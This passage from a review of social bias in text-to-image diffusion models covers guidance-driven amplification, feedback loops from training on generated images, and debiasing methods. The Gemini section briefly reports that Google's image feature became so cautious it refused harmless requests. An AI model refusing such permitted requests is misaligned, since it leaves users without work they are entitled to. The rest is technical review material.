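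The log-odds rule gets the direction right. For two equally common digits whose colors match 90% of the time, it predicts 98.8% at γ = 2. It cannot explain the results below the training level, because at γ = 1 it predicts exactly the share the generator learned. Roos and colleagues suggest that early numerical errors in a sampler with few steps push some pictures toward rare combinations. The rule therefore has to start from the share that a generator and its sampler produce without guidance, which can differ from the share in the training data.

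Their experiment on a large generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, varied the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise instead of guidance. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and no fresh noise, the model generated men in 94.9% to 98.7% of its pictures as the number of steps ranged from 6 to 250. The smallest sample had 673 pictures, so chance accounts for only about half a percentage point.

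A human preference score stopped improving early while the share of men kept rising, so the shift was not simply a side effect of better images. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training images, so their experiment can't show whether the output exceeded that share. But 3.8 points is close to the 4.35 points of amplification that Seshadri and colleagues found for short prompts. Auditors who don't fix the number of steps could mistake a difference in sampler settings for a difference between generators.

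### Guidance and gender in large generators

Kim and colleagues varied the guidance scale in three large generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 Klein. They generated pictures of people in 33 occupations at five scales per model, with 300 pictures per occupation and scale. They used CLIP to label gender and discarded pictures with a confidence below 70%.

On FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between guidance scales of 1 and 5. This version of FLUX.2 encodes prompts with the language model Qwen, so the shift did not require a CLIP text encoder.

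The log-odds rule can also be tested when the share without guidance is unknown. If the guidance scale goes from γ₁ to γ₂, the new logit should be γ₂/γ₁ times the old one, plus a constant that is the same for every prompt. The old and new shares should be equal at the general rate p(a), whichever two scales the researcher compares. Kim and colleagues plotted women's share at the highest scale against their share at the lowest, for 25 occupations with US workforce figures and four wordings of each prompt. A straight line fitted to the logits explained 88% to 96% of the variance, depending on the generator.

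On the two newer generators, the crossing was well above 50% women.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|
| Scales compared | 1.5 and 7.5 | 1 and 5 |
| Women's share that guidance leaves unchanged | 61% | 63% |
| Prompts for male-majority jobs where men's share rose | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Prompts for female-majority jobs where women's share rose | 70.8% | 39.6% |

If women are 55% of the unguided pictures for some job, the prompt makes women rarer than they are with no prompt, so more guidance produces more men. This is the chess-player case with the sexes reversed. Kim and colleagues inferred from the crossing points that both generators produce more women than men when given no prompt. To test this, they shifted the empty prompt's vector toward "male". The crossing points moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female amplification shrank.

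This may explain part of the default toward men that Girrbach and colleagues found in generators from the same two families. By Kim and colleagues' account, men gain in many jobs because guidance subtracts a general rate that favors women, although the default had looked like a popularity effect that favors men everywhere. This account doesn't fit Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the crossing was below 50%, so guidance should favor women in jobs with an even split. The male default that Gupta and Brown reported for that model therefore needs another cause, such as their labels.

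The rule predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Suppose a job's pictures show 70% women, against a general rate of 50%. At γ = 7.5, the default for early versions of Stable Diffusion, the rule predicts more than 99% women, a gain of almost 30 points. Seshadri and colleagues found an average amplification of only 4.35 points at that scale with matched captions. Some occupations were already so skewed that they could not shift much further, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The badge example suggests another reason, since a picture of a nurse usually contains enough clues to the job that the person's sex adds little information about it.

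The rule predicts that most of the change in shares happens at low scales. In the nurse example, going from γ = 1 to γ = 2 produces 14 of the 20 possible points of change. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy dataset of digits, where red stood for one gender and green for the other, and red's share rose from 20% to 80% across the digits. Without guidance, the generated shares were within 2 points of the training data. About two thirds of the later change occurred between the two lowest scales. The fitted curve crossed the no-change line at 45% red, compared with the 50% expected from the data. An audit that starts at a scale of 2.5, as theirs did for Stable Diffusion 1.5, probably misses the range where shares change most.

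In another test on the toy data, Kim and colleagues guided one diffusion model with each of two classifiers, one trained on the original colors and the other on data with the color shares reversed. The model amplified color bias in opposite directions under the two classifiers. By the same logic, a generator under CLIP guidance would take on CLIP's associations, even where they conflict with its own.

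They also tested classifier guidance on photographs of celebrities. Across guidance scales, the share of women varied by 20.6 points for "smiling" and 39.2 points for "blond hair". But those scales start at 0, where the classifier has no influence and the model generates faces in general. Some of the shift for "blond hair" would therefore be expected if women make up a larger share of blond celebrities than of celebrities overall.

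A prompt's wording can determine whether guidance raises or lowers the share of women. For some occupations, Kim and colleagues' four neutral prompts gave very different shares of women at the lowest guidance scale. If one prompt's share starts above the crossing and another's starts below it, guidance moves them further apart. That could be one reason Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated mostly male attorneys with one prompt and mostly female attorneys with another.

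The largest racial group did not always gain. On Stable Diffusion 3, it gained at a smaller group's expense for authors, but a smaller group gained for singers and scientists, and two groups grew for photographers. The log-odds rule allows all of these outcomes because it compares each group with its general rate, regardless of the group's rank. Kim and colleagues did not check whether general rates predict which groups gain, and they labeled race with CLIP without discarding uncertain cases.

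*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied three prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at scales up to 20. By CLIP's estimate, lawyers looked masculine and librarians feminine at every scale, while scientists stayed near parity. The scientist result is consistent with the rule if the general rate is also near parity. But the scientist prompt specified a lab coat and goggles, which may have given CLIP less evidence of the person's sex.

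Users cannot always undo the skew from guidance by lowering the guidance scale. Developers often train a second network to reproduce a guided generator's output with fewer calculations, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that any skew from guidance passes into the new network. Someone who audits only that network has no unguided version to compare it with.

### When the attribute is settled

The effect of guidance on who appears in a picture should depend on when the sampler determines this. Roos and colleagues' experiments with fresh noise give indirect evidence of when the sampler determines the background colors of digits. Their noise scale runs from 80, which is almost pure noise, down to nearly 0. Adding fresh noise raised the share of matching colors only between levels of about 40 and about 5. The likely reason is that the color is not yet determined above 40 and is already fixed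 below 5.

A background color is a coarse feature that covers the whole picture, so a person's sex may be determined at other noise levels. Rahman and colleagues decoded Stable Diffusion's unfinished pictures of people at each of 50 steps and used CLIP to estimate how masculine the person looked. They picked out pairs of pictures with almost identical estimates after 15 steps, and the final estimates within a pair often differed widely.

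This could mean that the person's sex was still undecided after 15 steps, or that the unfinished picture already determined it in ways CLIP could not detect in a blurred image. Rahman and colleagues conclude only that the estimate leaves out information that affects the outcome.

Pfrommer and colleagues note that the coarse structure of the starting noise determines a picture's overall layout. But the noise alone does not fix the person's sex. When Kim and colleagues kept the starting noise and the guidance scale the same and shifted only the empty prompt's vector, the person changed from a woman to a man, or the reverse.

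Guidance also has most of its influence in the noisy early steps, even when its scale is constant. In Jiang and Ma's formula, the weight on each noise level follows the rate at which the process adds noise, which is highest in those steps and varies by a factor of about 100 over a typical run. If a person's sex settles that early, guidance acts on it while the clothes and tools that would identify the job are still blurred.

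A researcher could test this by switching guidance on for one range of noise levels at a time, keeping the starting noise the same, and counting the women and men in the finished images. If the explanation is right, guidance in the late steps would sharpen uniforms and faces but barely change the proportions of women and men.

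## Feedback loops and homogenization in image generation

Guidance skews the images a generator makes, and some of those images may end up in the training data of later generators. If each generator exaggerates what it learned, the skew could grow with every version.

Generated images can influence later ones in three ways. Developers may train a model on images from earlier models, either on purpose or by accident when collecting data from the web. People or scoring models may filter which generated images get published, so that the next model trains on a selection. A generator and an image captioner can also run in a loop, each taking the other's output as input, without any training. Findings about one of these loops often don't apply to the others.

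### Retraining on unselected pictures

If a generator matched the distribution of its training data exactly, training on its own output would not change the mix of people in the images, apart from small chance variations. A skew grows steadily only if each successive generator adds to it.

Suppose 70% of the original photographs for a prompt are stereotype-consistent, and each generator's output has a stereotype-consistent share 5 percentage points higher than its training data. If developers train each new generator only on the previous one's output, the share climbs to 75%, 80%, 85% and so on. If generated pictures make up a fixed fraction m of each training set and the original photographs make up the rest, the share levels off at 5/(1 − m) points above that of the photographs. That is about 6 points when m is one fifth, 10 points when it is one half and 25 points when it is four fifths.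 When m is small, most of the excess comes from the latest generator's own amplification.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that real data can stabilize this loop. In their proof, λ is the weight of generated data relative to real data, so λ = 1 means equal amounts. If the loop starts close enough to the best model the network can represent, it returns to that model as long as λ < α/(2Lε). The term ε bounds the distance between that model's output and the real data, while α and L are constants that describe the shape of the training objective. A generator that fits the real data closely can therefore tolerate a large proportion of generated data, whereas an earlier proof covered proportions only up to one third.

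How much bias a generator adds depends partly on its design. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained small generators on handwritten digits, 90% sixes and 10% nines. The model with two encoding blocks nearly reproduced this split, while deeper models, with up to six blocks, tended to exaggerate it. The deeper models also made more varied pictures, so they amplified bias without homogenizing their output. Huh and colleagues predicted that larger models would amplify bias less. This result suggests the opposite, but an experiment with two kinds of digit is weak evidence about models trained on web images.

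Web data contain pictures from many generators, so models also learn from one another. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, treat the models as a network in which each trains on its own real data and a weighted mixture of generated data. They multiply each model's amplification factor by the weights it gives its sources and arrange the products in a matrix. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and each model fits its data well enough, the network returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance.

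Training on each other's output also makes the models more alike. Suppose women appear in 80% of one developer's nurse photographs and 40% of another's, and each developer trains on equal amounts of its own photographs and the other's output. If both generators reproduce their training data faithfully, their outputs settle at about 67% and 53% women. The average is still 60%, so the stereotype has not grown overall, but people who try both services see much less difference between them.

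### When people choose the pictures

Midjourney generates four pictures for each prompt, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the ones that users chose to enlarge. According to Ferbach and colleagues, the LAION-Aesthetics datasets also contain generated pictures, selected by a scoring model trained on human ratings. Most of the raters were from rich Western countries, according to the documentation of those ratings.

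Ferbach and colleagues describe the choice with a standard formula. The current generator draws K candidates, and a person picks candidate xₖ with probability

exp r(xₖ) / Σⱼ exp r(xⱼ)

where the reward r(x) is a number for how much people like picture x. The next generator then learns the distribution of the chosen pictures, perfectly by assumption. Each round multiplies the probability of a picture x by

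H(x) = average of K exp r(x) / [exp r(x) + Σᵢ exp r(xᵢ)]

where the sum covers the K − 1 other candidates, and the average covers all the candidates the generator might draw. This factor can never exceed K. As K grows without limit, it approaches exp r(x) divided by the average of exp r over the generator's output. Each round therefore multiplies probabilities by exp r, apart from rescaling, only if people choose among a very large number of pictures.

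The table shows what this does to a generator if 70% of its pictures fit a stereotype and people give those pictures a reward 0.5 higher but are otherwise indifferent.

| Pictures per choice | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 4 | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of retraining with unlimited choice give the same result as fine-tuning the first generator on the reward with a penalty weight of β = 1/t. People who publish their favorite images would be optimizing the next generator for their own tastes, even if no developer intended it.

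They also prove that the average of exp r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(exp r) / exp r*

where r* is the highest reward. The average cannot rise above exp r*, so the variance must shrink to zero. In the end only the pictures with the highest reward remain, in the proportions in which the first generator drew them.

That outcome is homogenized but not necessarily more stereotyped. If women are 80% of the nurses a generator produces, the loop ends at 95% when they are 95% of the nurses in its best-liked pictures, and at 60% when they are 60%.

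Even a seemingly neutral reward can change the mix of classes in generated images. Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, generating 50,000 images per round and keeping 2,500. In one test, the reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. The class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

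Mixing in real photographs limited the damage. When two thirds of each training set was real and one third curated, the classes stayed about equally common, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. This is partly arithmetic. If real data make up half of every training set, each type of picture keeps at least half of its original share, however strongly people dislike it. In the example with four pictures per choice, the stereotype-consistent share settles at about 76% with this mix. Without real data, it reaches 94% after five rounds and is still rising.

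Ferbach and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee, which applies if λ < 1/(K − 1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then stays below −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With K = 4 pictures per choice, this covers only training sets in which less than a quarter of the pictures are curated. Their stable experiment appears to fall outside the guarantee, since it kept one picture in 20 and a third of its training data was curated.

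The theory also assumes that everyone likes the same things. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) instead alternates at random between two rewards, each favoring a different type of picture. When one type becomes rare, selection by people who prefer it multiplies its share by a larger factor. The loop can then settle on a mixture of both types without any real data, although the pictures within each type still narrow toward the best-liked ones.

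Whether both types survive depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose 70% of choices favor the stereotype-consistent type, 30% favor the other, and each choice is made from a very large number of pictures. Under Falahati and colleagues' update rule, the stereotype-consistent share settles at 72% if each side's reward gap is 3. If the gap is 0.5, as in the table, the other type disappears. At that gap, it survives only if fewer than about 62% of choices favor the stereotype-consistent type.

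The people choosing images may also have different tastes from the people who use the generator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies an extreme case in which a competitor hires people to make bad choices. Ordinary users' average reward is guaranteed to keep rising only if the two groups' rewards are not negatively correlated, and adding real data is not enough to restore the guarantee. An automatic filter that disagreed with users could have the same effect.

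### Experiments on contaminated training data

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced 20% to 100% of the real images in two captioned datasets with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the original captions. They trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the larger dataset of about 2.8 million images and compared its treatment of different groups in 12 tests.

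Half of the tests showed no clear trend. In text-to-image search, the gap between age groups widened steadily as generated pictures replaced real ones, while the gap between skin tones stayed the same. In another test, pictures of women and pictures of men became more similar in how tightly they cluster in the vector space. The trend categories are loose, since Chen and colleagues list the gender gap in one search test both as shrinking and as having no clear trend.

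The researchers trained two image captioners on the smaller dataset and measured *leakage*, which is how much better a classifier can guess a person's skin tone from a model's captions than from human ones, once words that reveal it are masked. When generated pictures replaced all the real ones, leakage rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one captioner and was 2.2 both before and after for the other. Neither captioner showed a clear trend for gender.

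Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why bias did not rise everywhere. The original photographs may already have been as skewed as the generated ones. In one validation set, pictures of lighter-skinned people outnumber those of darker-skinned people by ten to one. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have hidden features that a model could have learned to associate with a group. If so, better generators will no longer hide those features.

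The experiment probably understates the effect of web contamination. Its prompts were the original captions, and Seshadri and colleagues found much less amplification with training captions than with short prompts. The experiment also covers only one round of training.

In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) retrained a generator on a mixture of original and generated pictures for up to ten rounds. In each round they also discarded poor pictures, partly using CLIP, and trained image classifiers on the result. They measured bias mainly as differences in a classifier's accuracy between subgroups of a class.

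Adding a color skew to a set of handwritten digits did not make bias grow much faster over the rounds. On a version of CIFAR, some accuracy gaps narrowed for classifiers trained from scratch, but classifiers that started from pretrained weights more often got worse. On photographs whose backgrounds predict the object, all the classifiers came to rely less on the background.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that each round multiplies bias by a factor that can be above or below 1, depending on the data, the classifier and the quality of the generated pictures. Changes in picture quality make their results hard to interpret. On the photographs with revealing backgrounds, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures rose from 51 in the second round to 186 in the third, so the classifiers may have changed simply because the pictures got worse.

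None of these experiments counts the women and men in a text-to-image generator's output after several rounds of retraining. Comparing successive public releases is a poor substitute. Gupta and Brown found no steady trend across four generations of Stable Diffusion, but the training data, the architecture and the developers' choices all changed between versions, so their audit could not isolate the effect of a feedback loop.

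### Generators and captioners without retraining

Homogenization can occur without retraining, as Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) showed in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They connected Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to LLaVA, a vision-language model that describes pictures. SDXL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They started from 100 sentences that a search algorithm had made as different in meaning as possible. They ran each sentence for 100 steps at seven settings of LLaVA's *temperature*, which controls how random its wording is, making 700 runs.

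Across the runs, the final images often showed scenes such as stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. When the researchers grouped the 700 final prompts by meaning, 12 groups fit best.

Changing the temperature did not prevent the drift. Consecutive descriptions differed more at high temperatures (an average cosine distance of about 0.22, compared with 0.13 at low temperatures), but the final prompts were about equally far from their starting points, at 0.87 and 0.85.

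Hintze and colleagues also paired each of four generators with each of four captioners and ran every pair 40 times. Every pair ended in clusters of similar pictures, so the drift is not specific to SDXL and LLaVA. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the descriptions changed from step to step, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%.

The figure of 12 motifs is less certain. The grouping method will divide any set of prompts into groups, and when Hintze and colleagues analyzed each temperature separately, 14 to 20 groups fit best, which is hard to reconcile with all the runs sharing only 12 endpoints. They measured how varied the starting prompts were but did not report the same measure for the final ones. The 50-word limit on descriptions probably also contributes to the drift, because it discards most of a picture's detail and the generator has to fill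 in the rest. The researchers could not test longer descriptions properly because their distance measure is not comparable between texts of different lengths.

Each run applies the same two models repeatedly, without changing their weights, adding pictures to a training set, or having a person select anything. Its endpoint therefore reflects the models' existing tendencies and isn't evidence of what a new model would learn if trained on their pictures. Hintze and colleagues compare the process to experiments in which each person reproduces a story or drawing from the previous person's version, and the results drift toward what people already expect. The experiment can't isolate CLIP's role, because all four generators use CLIP text encoders.

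A similar loop can change who appears in the pictures. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had a LLaVA model describe real photographs and Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw a new picture from each description. They used a single pass because further passes changed little. In a dataset of faces, women's share rose from 59% to 92% among happy faces and from 34% to 84% among angry faces. For happy people in a dataset of everyday scenes, the paper's text gives the same 59% and 92%, but its counts give 50% and 77%. Women's share of people playing sports rose from 9% to 20%, which goes against the stereotype.

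The descriptions rarely mention gender, so the generator determines it. Kim and colleagues inferred that Stable Diffusion 3 draws more women than men without a prompt, and version 3.5 may do the same. If so, a pass through the loop replaces the photographs' gender mix with the generator's default rather than amplifying their existing skew. Part of the change may also come from the labels, since a LLaVA model labeled the generated people and human annotators labeled the originals.

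### Search that favors generated pictures

Generated images can affect later models only if developers collect them for training. Ferbach and colleagues cite earlier work that found some in LAION-5B, and search engines could increase their number.

*Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) tests text-to-image retrieval models, which score pictures against a query much as CLIP does. The test collection contained real pictures and generated ones with similar content. The models tended to rank the generated pictures higher, although these fit the queries no better. Training the models partly on generated pictures strengthened this bias. The paper traces the bias to extra information that the image encoder adds to the vectors of generated pictures, which raises their scores. If it raises their scores for most queries, generated pictures behave somewhat like the hubs that match almost any text.

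A retrieval model that ranks generated pictures above real ones could create a feedback loop. People who search for a picture would find generated ones first and repost them, developers would collect more of them, and the next retrieval model would favor them more. A CLIP filter with the same preference would increase their share of the training data more directly. If generated pictures made up 10% of web pairs and passed the filter 1.5 times as often as real ones, they would make up 14% of the training data.

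The test covers only the ranking and the effect of training on generated pictures, not the reposting or the collecting. A preference for generated pictures doesn't by itself favor any group of people, but it would increase whatever skew the generators have by giving their pictures more weight.

### How far the recommender comparison holds

The recommender findings carry over best where they concern selection and worst where they concern popularity itself.

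| Finding about recommenders | Counterpart in image generation | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective gives popular items higher scores | In theory, contrastive training cancels this effect. Real CLIP scores favor some images with almost any text, but those images may not be common ones | Weakly |
| Showing only the top of the list concentrates choices | Filters, rankings and rewards keep only high-scoring pictures | Well, but the pictures kept are distinctive or well-liked, not necessarily common |
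| Limited models lose unusual tastes first | CLIP does worse on rare subjects | Partly, with little evidence about groups of people |
| Users' choices become training data | Pictures that people choose and publish can enter later training sets | In theory, but without a measurement at full scale |
| Personalization can make users as a group more varied | Image generators mostly don't personalize | Hardly at all |

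The closest counterpart to personalization is disagreement among the people who choose pictures. In Falahati and colleagues' model, this disagreement can preserve several types of picture, as different playlists did for types of podcast on Spotify. But this happens only if people's preferences are strong enough, and a service that ranks every picture by one score removes the disagreement.

Feedback loops in image generators also run more slowly, because major versions usually come out months apart. A recommender's log consists largely of choices among items it has shown, whereas people keep adding new photographs to the web. Real photographs should therefore limit feedback in image generators more than independent choices limit it in recommenders. Even so, concentration seemed to level off in Barlacchi and colleagues' recommender simulations, as it does in Ferbach and colleagues' theory when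 training includes real data.

Feedback loops could be harder to reverse in image generators than in recommender systems. A film that nobody recommends is still in the catalog, and a better recommender can bring it back, but a generator has no catalog. In Ferbach and colleagues' formula, a type of picture whose probability has fallen to zero stays at zero until someone adds real examples.

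## Correcting the skew in generated images

A developer can correct a skew without collecting new training data by changing how the generator samples, the prompt it receives, its weights, or which finished pictures reach the user. Each of these corrections needs a target mix of people for the pictures to show. Suppose women are 80% of the nurses in the training pictures and 90% of working nurses. Ten pictures of a nurse should then show eight women if the target is the training data, nine if it is the workforce, five if it is equal shares of women and men, and however many the user chooses if the user sets the target.

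### Choosing the target

For a developer who only wants to undo amplification, the natural target is each group's share of the training images. Matching these shares requires no outside statistics and no view of how society should look, and a generator that matches them adds nothing to a feedback loop. But the shares carry over every skew in who posts pictures and which pictures the filters kept. A generator that exactly matched Stable Diffusion 1.5's training images would show women as CEOs at only about half their actual share of American CEOs.

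Matching real-world demographic shares gives viewers an accurate impression of who does a job. But a prompt may fit several job categories, as "cleaner" did in the audits, or none. The statistics also vary by country. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets the user choose American or global figures.

Giving each group an equal share of the images requires no demographic statistics and is easy to check, and most of the studies that Wan and colleagues reviewed measure bias by how far the images are from equal shares. But the result depends on which groups are listed. With three racial groups, white people get a third of the images, and with four, a quarter. Any group missing from the list gets no share. Equal shares can also hide a real imbalance, for instance in illustrations for an article about how few women run large companies.

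Letting users specify the mix they want avoids imposing one answer on everyone. Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, interviewed eight people, most of them artists or designers, about the variety they needed. Some wanted unequal mixes, such as a designer who asked for mostly centered compositions and a few with the subject in a corner. However, when someone types only "a nurse", the developer still has to choose a default. Users can also choose to leave people out. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, point out that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero.

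### Gemini and prompts that fix the answer

Google's Gemini app is the best-known case of a correction applied to the wrong prompts. The app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024, and Google withdrew the feature about three weeks later after complaints described in Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The pictures included racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes (Friedrich, Welsch et al., 2025, *Beyond Overcorrection*).

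In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to return a range of people for requests such as football players, but had not allowed for prompts where a range makes no sense. Separately, the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. The post doesn't give the shares Google aimed for, so the target may not have been equal shares, but any fixed mix would have been wrong for a prompt asking for Wehrmacht soldiers.

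The same target can therefore be reasonable for "a doctor" and wrong for "a pope". Six months later, Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) report described the aim as variety within the requirements of the prompt. This requires a system to detect whether the prompt leaves the attribute open.

*EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) corrects the skew inside the generator, in the layers where the prompt's words act on regions of the picture. The method compares prompts that differ only in a word such as "male" to find the direction in which that word moves the layers' output. At the first sampling step, it measures how far the output already points that way. It compares this signal with a threshold halfway between the averages for prompts like "a male doctor" and prompts like "a doctor". If the signal is above the threshold, the generator continues as usual. Otherwise, the method removes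 the existing gender signal and adds that of a gender picked at random. This reduced the average distance from equal shares by up to 87% on four generators. Because the threshold comes from prompts that name the attribute, the method may miss a prompt that only implies it, such as "a pope".

Friedrich and colleagues use a language model for the same check. Their benchmark has 60 prompts, of which 20 leave gender and race open ("farmer"), 20 imply a gender ("nun") and 20 imply a race ("samurai"). Most of the nine generators they tested rarely showed groups that the prompt excluded, but left out many that it allowed. Adobe's Firefly showed the widest range but also made the most errors on prompts that imply a gender or race. The team then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One was a simplified version of Fair Diffusion, an earlier method that guides the image toward a word such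 as "male" or "female". Picking the word at random varied the gender of CEOs, but also that of popes, who are always men. Asking the language model Llama 3 which attributes were open and writing suitable ones into the prompt gave the best results on both kinds of prompt.

These scores record which groups appear, not how often, so they can't show whether a generator meets a target. Some of the benchmark's answers are also debatable. For example, it lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that imply a race.

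### Weaker or shorter guidance

Lowering the guidance scale moves the output back toward the shares that the generator learned, but it also loosens the match to the prompt. Kim and colleagues instead keep the scale and shift the empty prompt's vector, as they did when testing the default toward men. They choose the shift for each prompt so that the lowest and highest scales give about the same gender shares. On FLUX.2, this reduced the average variation in women's share between scales from 15.9 to 8.4 percentage points, while CLIP's measure of prompt match barely changed, from 28.18 to 28.17.

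Women's share in the average occupation was still 36 points away from 50% at the worst guidance scale, compared with 44 points before the correction. Removing the effect of guidance can be enough if the target is the mix the generator learned, but equal shares need further correction. Finding the right shift also takes a search for every prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, a version that needs less computation, estimating the shift from ten test images, cut the variation only from 9.9 to 8.6 points, while the full search cut it to 7.8.

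The same study found that a correction made at one guidance scale can fail at another. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that developers fine-tuned toward equal shares still varied by 19.3 points between scales, and the adjusted empty prompt reduced the variation to 9.4 points.

Developers can also switch guidance off for part of the run. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that guidance harms pictures in the noisiest steps, does little in the last ones and helps only in between. Restricting it to the middle steps saved time and lowered the FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, from 1.81 to 1.40 on ImageNet. If a person's sex settles in the noisy early steps, this should also bring the shares of men and women closer to those produced without guidance, but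 the experiment did not measure those shares.

### Steering the prompt embedding

Text Embedding Steering, a method from July 2026, changes the vectors that represent the prompt while the picture forms. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, describe these steps:

1. The system draws a quick preview for each starting noise.
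2. CLIP scores the previews against descriptions such as "male" and "female". The system ranks them and assigns half to each sex, or a third to each of three racial groups.
3. During steps 4 to 19 of 40, the system estimates what the finished picture will look like. CLIP compares the estimate with the assigned description, the opposite one and the original prompt.
4. The system adjusts the prompt's vectors to bring the picture closer to the assigned description and to the prompt, with a penalty for moving the vectors too far. The next step uses the new vectors.

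The gender part of the objective has the same form as CLIP's training loss, with "male" and "female" as the only captions. A small adjustment before step 4 adds little. Used alone, it reduced the gender imbalance only from 0.82 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means equal shares, while the repeated adjustments alone reduced it to 0.29.

In the main test, on six occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. Prompt match stayed about the same, but it was scored with CLIP, and the method directly optimizes that score. The FID improved from 259 to between 226 and 229, but its reference photographs came from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, gender and age, so a more even mix of people improves the FID even if no single picture looks better.

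The main drawback is speed. Each picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2 and needed nearly three times as much graphics memory. For prompts of the form "a photo of a nurse", FID worsened from 275 to 304 for gender. The size of that change is uncertain, because every baseline figure in this test matches the one the paper gives elsewhere for a different generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which also works on prompt vectors, applies a correction to Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose nurses were nearly all women and whose farmers were about 98% men. The correction made the gender balance more even for both occupations, but picture quality fell at the stronger settings.

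*LightFair* fine-tunes the text encoder's output so that a neutral prompt lies equally close to pictures of each group. To protect image quality, it uses the corrected encoder for only part of the generation process. It reports that, without this correction, neutral prompts are closer to some groups than to others in CLIP's vector space, and that the network that draws the picture then widens the gap. This is some of the most direct evidence that the text encoder contributes to the skew, although it relies on CLIP's own distances.

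### Steering a whole batch

EquiSteer picks a sex at random for each picture, so men and women appear equally often only on average. In a batch of ten, eight or more pictures will show the same sex about 11% of the time. Batch methods instead set quotas for each sex.

*Balancing Act* (2024) trains a small predictor that estimates the mix of people in a batch from the generator's internal activations, then pushes the batch toward the desired mix. The predictor needs labeled examples of each attribute. d'Audiffret and colleagues replace it with an adapter that predicts the vector that SigLIP 2, a contrastive model, would give the finished picture. This lets a user describe any attribute in a sentence. At each generation step, the system scores every unfinished picture against each description, then assigns pictures to groups so that the quotas are filled with the least total change. With a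 quota of five men and five women, it assigns the five pictures that look most like men to the male group. The system nudges each picture toward its assigned group and repeats the calculation at the next step.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between the actual and equal shares fell from 0.56 to 0.20 for gender, from 0.75 to 0.21 for age and from 0.56 to 0.20 for race. If the gap is the usual Euclidean distance, the gender figures correspond roughly to a shift from a 90–10 split to 64–36. FID, measured against a balanced reference set, improved slightly from 120 to between 111 and 115.

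Images of male nurses remained hard to produce, because guidance can only push toward images the generator can make. Steering one attribute also changed others. In a test on celebrity faces, changing the share of people with eyeglasses changed the share of women. Steering faces toward a gender target also made every face look straight at the camera, so the team added a term that pushes images toward rarer poses and features.

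### Rewriting the prompt

Writing the desired attribute into the prompt is the simplest remedy, since generators nearly always follow an explicit gender word. *Who Defines Fairness?* uses a language model to turn one request into several, such as requests for a doctor with light, medium or dark skin, in the proportions the user wants. Michelessa and colleagues' tool, Varif.ai, lets the user set the proportions by dragging the bars of a chart, then samples a label for each image and adds it to the prompt. These methods don't change the generator, so they also work with closed commercial systems.

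A general instruction to be fair or diverse works less well. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the gains in ENTIGEN, an early study of such instructions, as modest and sensitive to wording. In Kim, Kim and Baik's tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, ENTIGEN's method reduced the gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.42, but the racial imbalance only from 0.63 to 0.55. It also widened the gap between racial groups in how well the images matched the prompt.

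### Fine-tuning for a mix

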